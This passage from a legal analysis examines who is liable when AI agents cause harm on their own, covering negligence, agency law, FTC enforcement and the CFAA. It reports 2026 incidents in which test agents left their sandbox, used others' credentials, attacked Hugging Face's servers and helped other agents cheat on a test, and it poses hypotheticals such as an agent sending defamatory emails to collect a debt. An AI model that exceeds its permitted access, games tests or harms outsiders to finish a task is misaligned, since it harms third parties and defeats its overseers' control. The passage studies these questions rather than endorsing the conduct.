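| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $2 million |
| Total expected cost | $5 million | $3 million |

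The precaution would cost the developer $2 million and prevent $4 million of expected loss, so leaving it out is negligent. If the loss then happened, the victims could prove causation fairly easily, because the precaution would have prevented four out of five such losses and a civil claimant only has to show that causation is more likely than not. The developer would owe the full $500 million, assuming the law compensates that kind of loss.

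A developer that pays for the isolation has taken reasonable care, at least if no other worthwhile precaution was available. The remaining $1 million of expected loss then falls on the victims, who would have no negligence claim. That figure is an average over 1,000 years, with no loss in 998 of them and a $500 million loss in each of the other two. Negligence law would not require the developer to spend another $1.5 million to eliminate the risk, because doing so would save only $1 million.

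As in design-defect cases, a jury would rarely do this arithmetic precisely, and some scholars object to the calculation itself. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that the law should require people to prevent physical injury as far as reasonably possible, even when prevention costs more than it is expected to save.

The uncompensated remainder is a bigger problem for AI agents than for most ordinary software, because nobody yet knows how to train an agent that never chooses a harmful step. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the most general and flexible claim available against developers of the large models that agents run on. Both positions can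 be correct. Negligence law gives developers a good reason to pay for the $2 million precaution, but the $1 million stays uncompensated unless another rule covers it, such as liability without proof of fault.

### Have the incidents of 2026 made this harm foreseeable?

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed against OpenAI on November 16, calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. However, the state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, so the case may never produce a ruling on negligence. Florida included a negligence claim in a June lawsuit against OpenAI, according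 to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that suit is about ChatGPT.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that California was targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab". In a negligence case, this could help the company argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it would also come close to admitting that the industry knew about the problem. Abungu also notes that courts have found whole industries' customs to fall short of reasonable care. The AI industry's customary safeguards may be weak. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

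Courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. For OpenAI in July, the most damaging evidence would be its own earlier alerts, which the public had not seen, about agents probing the network. Other companies could more plausibly have been surprised then. After the detailed reports of late August, a developer would struggle to persuade a jury that it had no reason to expect an agent to get around a restriction, use someone else's credentials or attack an outside system to finish a task.

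The published incidents also affect the cost-of-care comparison. The isolation in the example removes four-fifths of the risk, so it is worth $2 million only if the chance of the $500 million loss without it was at least 0.5 percent (0.8 × 0.5 percent × $500 million = $2 million). A developer that reasonably put the chance at 0.1 percent before 2026 would have expected the precaution to save only $400,000, and would not have been negligent in leaving it out. A developer that made the same estimate today would have to explain why the published incidents had not raised it.

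The incidents matter less for some defendants and some harms. A dentist who buys an agent to manage appointments can't reasonably be expected to read technical reports about cyberattack tests, though the dentist should heed a clear warning from the seller. The dentist could also argue that the worst incidents happened in tests with the usual safeguards switched off. Reports of hacking also don't make every physical accident foreseeable. In another of Abungu's examples, a home agent turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The developer would have a better argument that it had no warning of that, although anyone who connects software to a stove should probably consider the risk of fire.

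Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected behavior as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Monroy may be right about jurors, but whether harm was foreseeable is a separate question from whether someone was careless. Car crashes are foreseeable, and a driver who crashes has not necessarily been careless. The parts company would still have to identify something the marketing firm or the developer should have done differently, and show that doing so would probably have kept the agent out.

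## When a company answers for its AI agent's acts

A company that took reasonable care has a good defense to a negligence claim, but that defense does not protect an employer when its employee caused the harm. If a courier company trains its drivers well and one of them carelessly runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the company has to pay even though it did nothing wrong itself. This is vicarious liability, one party's liability for the wrongful act of another who acts on its behalf. If it applied to AI agents, it could cover the losses that remain after a developer or deployer has taken every worthwhile precaution. It is doubtful that it does apply, because courts developed it for people.

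### How one person comes to answer for another

The rules come from agency law, in which a "principal" has another person, the "agent", act for them. The agent is called a "legal agent" here to avoid confusion with AI agents. Under the standard US definition, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal agrees that the other person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents.

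Benefiting from someone's work does not make a company answerable for that person's acts if it has no control over the work. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case in which a website published a claim that a woman owned looted paintings. A sponsor had given the operator $8,000 but had no right to decide what he published, so the judges agreed that the sponsor did not have to answer for him.

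For contracts, the main issue is authority. A legal agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. They have apparent authority if the other party to the deal reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that they have authority. A principal may therefore have to honor a deal it had privately forbidden. In 1917, Thomas Edison's record company had to pay singers on ordinary terms, although it had told the man who hired them to offer only pay that depended on concert revenue. The singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

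Apparent authority has limits, though. DeMott also describes a railroad that sold scrap railcars to a man whose $115,757.36 check bounced. The railroad sued the firm whose domain name appeared in his email address. The court ruled against the railroad, reasoning that otherwise anyone with a company email address, "down to the night watchman", could sign contracts as if they were the company's president.

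An employer is liable for torts an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes what the American Law Institute calls an "independent course of conduct", often called a frolic by lawyers, which the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A courier who runs a red light to deliver a parcel on time is acting within the scope of employment, even if the company forbids running red lights, but a courier who takes the van to the beach for the weekend is acting outside it.

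A legal agent counts as an employee for this purpose only if the principal has the right to control how the agent works, not just what the agent delivers. A homeowner who hires a roofing firm therefore usually doesn't have to pay when the roofers carelessly drop a tile on a neighbor.

### A computer program as a legal agent

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, says a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent because it is not a person with rights and obligations. Agency law treats it as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Kleinberger (2011) likewise writes in an agency-law textbook that a program cannot be a legal agent even when it acts as an intermediary.

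This rule helps victims in one respect. According to DeMott, a program that malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated is not like an employee on a frolic. So the marketing firm in the earlier example could not avoid liability by arguing that its AI agent was on a frolic when it entered the parts company's servers.

But the rule doesn't give the parts company a claim either. People who use an instrument are not automatically liable for everything it does, and without some other rule the victim still has to prove a defect or carelessness. DeMott also wrote in about 2006, when an "electronic agent" was a program that made deals within limits written into its code. A court could reasonably ask whether the comparison with a fax machine still applies to software that looks for a password when it finds a locked folder.

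### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

The status of software is less of a problem in contract law because legislatures addressed it more than 25 years ago. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar definition. Baker McKenzie considers it broad enough to include modern AI agents.

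Under the federal act, nobody can reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act leaves courts to decide when an action is attributable.

Suppose a bakery asks an AI agent to reorder flour, and it orders 400 sacks for $10,000 instead of the usual 40 for $1,000. The bakery can't cancel just because no human approved the order. If it had given the AI agent its account with the supplier and a $15,000 spending limit, the supplier would have a strong case that the order was the bakery's. The bakery would have a better case if the AI agent had found the owner's password and ordered from a supplier the bakery had never dealt with, because the bakery would have done nothing to make that supplier trust the order.

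The bakery could also lose a good argument by what it does later. The law firm FKKS describes a rule called ratification, under which people who knowingly keep the benefit of a deal they never authorized can become bound by it. Baking with the extra flour after discovering the mistake would probably count as ratification.

Actual authority is harder to apply, because it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed and a program has no beliefs that the law recognizes. Baker McKenzie suggests looking at the permissions, credentials and instructions the company gave the AI agent. That seems a sensible substitute, although a spending limit shows only how much money the bakery was prepared to risk, which may be more than the price of the flour it wanted.

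### What courts have decided

Three rulings often come up in discussions of who is responsible for what AI does, but none held a company vicariously liable for a tort committed by software.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled for Jake Moffatt against Air Canada. According to FKKS, it reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so the airline was liable for its own carelessness. The decision came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts.

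In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged legal agent is a company. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software rejected his job applications because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers who used its software. FKKS describes the court as reasoning that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent, but it matters more that employers had allegedly handed the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, a legal person that can be sued.

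*Mobley* suggests that a company selling AI may be liable along with the business that uses it. But the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege that the software had a disproportionate effect on protected groups, which the plaintiff can prove without showing that anyone, human or software, meant to discriminate.

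The German ruling goes furthest in treating AI output as a company's own act. On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of a preliminary injunction that two related publishers had sought against Google. Google's search box suggested searching for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and the AI summary for that search stated that there was indeed evidence of dubious practices. The summary also linked the publishers to other companies, although none of the pages it cited made that connection.

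The court held that the statements were Google's because the summary contained new, independently worded statements, and Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying information from other websites and that users could check the links. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the other websites had never made the false claims.

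The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not have to prove fault to get it, because German law lets people stop an interference with their rights even if the person responsible was careful. A claim for damages would ordinarily require fault, so the ruling does not establish that Google must pay for every mistake its AI makes. The court also did not decide whether Google had to check a summary before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not checked.

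Other German courts may not follow the Munich ruling. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that four days later a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. That court thought users understood the summaries as information drawn from other websites, with Google providing only the technical framework. The Munich claims were different, but the two courts disagree about whose statements the summaries are. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

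### A developer, a deployer and a user

Google trained the AI, put it in its own search engine and displayed the result, so the Munich court had only one company to consider. Agents often involve at least three parties. Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a software company uses it to build a debt-collection agent, and a plumber subscribes. The plumber tells the agent to get a builder to pay an overdue $8,000 invoice by Friday. The builder doesn't reply, so the agent emails the builder's customers and falsely claims that the builder is insolvent. One of them cancels a $60,000 job.

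If a human debt collector had sent those emails, the builder could sue the collector for defamation and perhaps the collector's employer as well. With an AI agent, all three parties have some claim to be the principal and some reason to deny it:

| Party | What it controls | Why it might be the principal | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and updates | Its training shaped how the AI agent responds when a debtor ignores it | It had no part in this debt and gave no instructions about it |
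| Software company | The standing instructions, tools, email access and logs | It can watch, restrict and stop the work | It was collecting the debt for the plumber, not for itself |
| Plumber | The task and the deadline | The AI agent wrote in the plumber's name, to get the plumber paid | The plumber can't see or change how it works |

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by anonymous authors, describes five possible arrangements of these roles. For instance, a traveler who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight may be only the other party to a deal with the airline, even though the AI agent seems to work for the traveler. In another example, a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch novels to publishers. The paper concludes that the agency itself would have to be the novelist's legal agent and take full responsibility for what its AI agents do.

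On that view, the software company is the plumber's legal agent, and the AI agent is a tool the company uses. This seems the best fit because the software company has the most control over the daily work. The plumber would then usually not be liable for the emails, for the same reason the homeowner isn't liable for what the roofers do. But a court could decide differently if the plumber had written detailed instructions and approved messages, or if the developer ran the whole service itself.

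The law allows a principal's legal agent to appoint a "subagent", and it allows two principals to share one legal agent. Neither rule easily solves the problem. A subagent has to be a person, and *Agents Aren’t Agents* adds that the AI agent may have to put the developer's rules ahead of the user's wishes. Joint principals would have to appoint the legal agent together, but the developer and the plumber may not know of each other. The companies' terms of service will probably assign the blame to someone else, but the builder never agreed to them.

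Even if a court settled who the principal was, it would have to decide whether the emails were within the scope of the work. If a human collector had sent them, they probably would be, because collecting the debt was the assigned job and the lie was meant to get the plumber paid. Most self-directed harm that results from how an agent chooses to do its assigned task would also meet this test, even if someone had forbidden the means it used.

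The question is harder when an AI agent pursues a goal that nobody assigned. Suppose the builder pays on Thursday, and the agent spends the weekend warning local businesses about other late payers. A human collector who did that might be on a frolic, unless they thought it would help the plumber's business. The answer depends on the collector's intent, and an AI agent's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of anything comparable. Some agents in the July incident gave up their chance of passing a test to help other agents cheat. A lawyer could describe this as a misguided way of doing the assigned exercise or as an abandonment of it.

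### Vicarious liability needs a wrong to pass on

To hold an employer liable for an employee's act, a claimant must normally show that the employee committed a tort and did so within the scope of the job. A claim based on an AI agent's act fails the first requirement because the agent has no legal duties to breach. The builder therefore cannot recover the $60,000 from the software company on this basis, even though the loss is as large as it would have been with a human collector.

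The builder may still win by proving that the software company was careless, or by persuading a court to treat the emails as the company's own statements, as the Munich court did with Google's summaries. But if those claims fail, a company that replaces an employee with software may owe less for the same mistakes. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

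In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) proposes that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that would be liable for a human writer's inaccuracies would then also be liable for an AI's. Schneier argues that companies would otherwise have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI systems that "absolve employers whenever they make a mistake".

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use that law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and they worry that treating software like a human representative encourages claims that it is conscious or has human-level intelligence. *Agents Aren't Agents* objects that liability cannot discipline a model, which has no money or reputation to lose. This objection is weaker against Schneier's proposal, because the deployer would face the threat of damages and has both money and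 a reputation to lose.

A court or legislature could adopt the proposal without pretending that software is a person. It could ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and make the deployer pay if so. This would work fairly well for carelessness. A human collector who called the builder insolvent without checking would have been careless, and a jury could apply the same standard to the emails. It would work less well for torts that require intent, and it would do little about the choice between the developer, the software company and the plumber. (Another proposal would give the AI system legal duties of its own, so that it could breach them.)

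### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, may be able to avoid this difficulty. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so the agency can examine a company's own conduct without first finding that an AI agent committed a wrong.

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He also criticized human-like language about AI as a way to shield companies from liability, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, Ferguson said, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?"

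That comparison fits misuse better than self-directed harm. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the hard cases are those where a tool does something other than what it was told. Ferguson's broader point still holds, because a company can be responsible for releasing or using such a tool. But it is unclear from these remarks which company is responsible. Ferguson spoke of businesses that use AI agents, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that safety depends on making "the creators" liable, as Stanciuc reports.

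Ferguson took a narrower view of developers' liability in 2024, when, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recounts the argument that the unfairness rule requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that the agency should not punish a developer just because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC canceled its order against Rytr in 2025. The two positions are compatible because the wrongdoer in Rytr's case would have been a dishonest customer, while no person is the wrongdoer when an AI agent causes harm on its own. The consumer injury requirement could still limit the FTC's response to an attack on another company's servers.

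Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported on September 30, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the group that studied the July agents. Zweifel-Keegan says the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. The agency also plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

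By mid-October, the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC requested documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. A subpoena is not an accusation of breaking the law, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order the company to change its practices and seek fines if the company disobeys. These measures could make future incidents less likely, but a business whose servers an AI agent had already breached would still need its own legal claim to recover its losses.

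## Offences that require a guilty mind

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), would help the parts company that was breached more than product liability law would. It makes breaking into a computer a federal crime and also lets the victim sue. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) lists investigation costs, repairs and business losses among what a victim can claim, and product liability law leaves most of those out. But the CFAA is aimed at intruders who meant to get in, and nobody at the marketing firm or the developer meant the agent to enter the parts company's servers.

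Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Some civil wrongs require one too. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, use the four levels in the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on for their criminal laws. A manager at the marketing firm could have had any of them:

| Mental state | What the manager was thinking |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted the agent to get into the servers |
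| Knowledge | Didn't care about the servers, but was practically certain the agent would enter them |
| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk that the agent would break in somewhere, and ran it anyway without a good reason |
| Negligence | Never thought about the risk, but should have |

Defendants seldom admit what they were thinking, so juries usually infer it from what they did and knew.

### What the CFAA says about intent

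The basic offence is intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorization and obtaining information from it. Almost any computer connected to the internet qualifies. Another offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be guilty of this second offence if it switched off a model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws, and left it a route to outside networks.

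That argument has a weak point, because "recklessly" in the statute describes the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. A company that recklessly relied on a sandbox to contain its agents did not intend them to enter anyone else's servers.

Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents, and in both the defendant meant to reach the computers affected. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose program had copied itself across university, government and military computers without further direction. He had written it to get into other people's computers, partly by guessing passwords, but he did not expect it to spread so fast or to crash many machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche had deliberately sent a remote software update that a car owner said caused unintended damage. The court found that the owner had adequately alleged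 intent.

The CFAA allows a civil claim by anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation". The parts company would therefore have to prove the same intent that a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof.

### Whose access, and whose permission?

A court has to decide who the intruder was before asking what the intruder intended. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the first federal appeals court to consider this question for an AI agent did so in a dispute about shopping.

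Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI agent called the Assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. The customers had agreed to let the Assistant use their accounts, but Amazon had sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop.

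Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on March 9, 2026, to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures had kept entering Facebook accounts, with the account holders' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, a website's owner can bar an agent even if the user has given it permission.

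The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on August 4. The court reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. According to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), they noted that the Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, and they wrote that it "cannot operate wholly independently". They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users of AI agents to prosecution.

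The appeal ruling therefore did not settle whether an agent inherits its user's permission. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges never decided whether the access was authorized, or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires, because their finding about who accessed the site was enough. They left Amazon free to restrict its customers through its terms of service, and left open whether another developer might control its agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a computer. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, expects courts to examine closely how much a provider does for its users, and to hold the provider responsible once it crosses some "currently invisible line".

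Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's lawsuit can continue in the lower court because the appeal concerned only a temporary order.

EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, notes that the judges did not need to consider an AI's "intent". Amazon's customers wanted the Assistant to log in, so both the intent and the access were theirs. But an agent that picks its own way in can gain access its user did not intend. In the earlier sales-file example, the employee may use the shared drive but not the locked folder. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that under *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court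 decision, people exceed their authorized access when they take information from an off-limits part of a computer, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. If the agent is only a tool, the employee has entered the locked folder without knowing it.

| | Perplexity's Assistant | The locked sales folder | The July attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accessed the computer? | The customer | Probably the employee | Probably OpenAI, which set the task and ran the agents |
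| With permission? | The customer's, over Amazon's objection | For the drive, but not the folder | No |
| Did a person intend that access? | Yes | No | No |

The ruling makes it easier to say that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers, because there was no separate user to whom the access could be attributed. It doesn't help show that OpenAI intended that access.

California's computer-access law may be a little more promising. In Perplexity's case, the judges read it the same way but described its focus as the person "accessing or causing the access". The advocacy group that sued OpenAI under that law in September could argue that OpenAI caused the access. It would still have to deal with the word "knowingly", which appears throughout the law's list of offences.

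### How a company comes to have a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so US courts normally treat an employee's intent as the company's. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about illegal railroad discounts, federal courts have been able to convict a company of a crime that an employee committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an analyst at the marketing firm uses a leaked password to copy the parts company's prices, the court can attribute the analyst's intent to the firm, usually even if the firm had forbidden the copying. If an AI agent does the same thing, there is no employee's intent to attribute.

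Prosecutors can sometimes establish what a company knew by combining the knowledge of several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the court let the jury add together what different employees knew. The same method might work against a developer if one team knew that its agents had been probing the network and another knew that the network had a way out. Combining those facts would show that the developer knew of a danger, but it wouldn't show a decision to break in if no employee had made one.

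Alston & Bird suggest that prosecutors could also use willful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), requiring that the defendant believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A firm might meet that test if it deleted its agent's logs because it suspected they would show break-ins, but merely never thinking to look at the logs would not be enough.

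According to the same advisory, when a user gives an agent a vague instruction, courts may consider whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to satisfy the CFAA's mental element. This seems doubtful, because foreseeability is a test for negligence, not for knowledge or intent.

A tester who has been warned repeatedly could still come close to knowing that an incident will happen. In the UK test, Mythos 5 acted against real targets in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. A tester who knew that rate and started one more run would be taking a serious risk, though the run would probably go fine. If the tester started 20 more, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 99 percent, assuming the rate stayed the same and the runs were independent (1 − 0.79²⁰). That may amount to practical certainty, but courts are wary of this kind of statistical knowledge. For example, a company that builds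 skyscrapers for decades can be almost sure that some worker will die, but nobody charges it with knowingly killing people.

### When reckless deployment might be enough

Gervais and Nay think recklessness is a promising basis for criminal liability because it focuses on the decision to deploy the agent rather than the moment of harm. A person made that decision, and a prosecutor can ask what that person knew at the time.

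Gervais and Nay ran an experiment to show what deployers can be expected to know. They told an AI agent to build a small server program with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files, conflicting connections and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal and hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It did best when all four problems occurred at once, apparently because it then stopped patching and found another approach. Gervais and Nay conclude that a company releasing such agents into a high-risk field can't credibly call the resulting harm a pure accident.

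The experiment is only limited evidence, because an agent that works hard to build a server won't necessarily break into someone else's. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence that some agents will. Recklessness also requires that a particular person was actually aware of the risk. A developer's security staff may well be aware of it, but a small business owner who buys an agent to send invoices probably isn't.

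Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to relax a safeguard before making it, since a written risk analysis can be a defense. The analysis could also help the prosecution, because if it describes the danger, it proves that the company knew about it. The defense therefore depends on what the company did next.

Recklessness is enough for some crimes, including manslaughter in many states. If an agent shut down hospital equipment and a patient died, a prosecutor could bring a case based on reckless deployment without relying on the CFAA. Those crimes are of little use against a break-in that physically hurts nobody. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create endangerment offences, which would punish people for deploying a badly controlled AI system even if no harm followed. They would limit these offences to high-risk settings, because broad ones could discourage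 useful work.

### An executive order about people who use AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents reached the internet. Cohen and colleagues quote its instruction to the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". The instruction covers people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that is then used for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

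Both descriptions fit a criminal who sends an agent to steal customer records, but they fit the July attack poorly. OpenAI employed agents, but not to break into Hugging Face, and the agents sought the data to cheat on a test.

The executive order does not widen the CFAA, as Alston & Bird note. It may lead prosecutors to bring more cases, but they would have to prove the same intent in each. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate what an executive order can do when they write that companies testing or deploying agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

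### Is there really a gap?

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, argues that what OpenAI's agents did would be a felony if a human had done it, a view many people find intuitive. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. The hearing partly addressed whether the law can deal with such attacks.

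Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that the development of AI agents was "exposing gaps" in the law on cyberattacks, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He said the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he also praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, and said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could hold companies to account in civil courts.

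Hawley took a simpler view. If a company makes a product recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee talked about competition with China and the need to keep innovating. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", which presumably means courts can't enforce them.

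Some of the hearing's examples involved no gap in the law. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an AI model that guided attackers into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 login credentials. Those attackers are guilty under existing law, whatever tool they used. The gap in the CFAA is narrower than some of the speeches suggested. It arises when an agent enters a computer and no person intended it to. Even then, the victim may have other claims, though carelessness can be hard to prove and financial losses can be hard to recover.

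Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. The CFAA already lets victims sue, so the proposal would be useful if it removed the need to show that a human intended the attack.

### Presuming that an AI program intends what it does

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules based on intent could give AI a kind of immunity. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead hold the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program to a standard of reasonable care.

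Ayres and Balkin argue that intent requirements exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that speakers had some awareness of how others would take their words, because people who feared punishment for a misunderstanding would say less. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, but the people who build and use programs can be frightened. The Ninth Circuit had that concern about Perplexity's users.

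The presumption is also broader than the tort rule Ayres and Balkin compare it to. That rule treats people as intending a result only when they know it is certain or nearly certain to happen, while the presumption also covers the many foreseeable results that are less likely.

In the parts company's case, the presumption would establish that the agent meant to get into the servers. Because the company can't sue the agent, its hacking claim would become a negligence claim under the second part of the proposal, and would depend on whether the marketing firm and the developer took reasonable care. The company would benefit if the CFAA's broader list of losses applied to that claim, but it would recover nothing from firms that had been careful. That is hard to reconcile with another of Ayres and Balkin's principles, that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.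 If a human analyst had broken in to do the marketing firm's work, the firm could have been liable even if it had been careful.

Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money. In a criminal trial, the proposal would face a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. A presumption about a program's intent is slightly different, but a court would probably see the resemblance if the program's user faced prison.

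### Deciding intent from a list of factors

Gervais and Nay propose letting courts treat some AI conduct as intentional without making AI systems legal persons. A court would apply a list of factors to the system's behavior and attribute the result to the people or companies behind it. In their experiments, they look for autonomy, persistence and initiative, which courts already use as evidence of what humans intend. They point out that the law has long attributed intentions to companies, which have no minds either.

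This would distinguish harm caused by a system's self-directed actions from malfunction well, because an agent that searches for a password shows a lot of initiative, while a retry loop shows none. It could also help with torts that require intent, where Schneier's idea of treating the deployer like an employer has problems.

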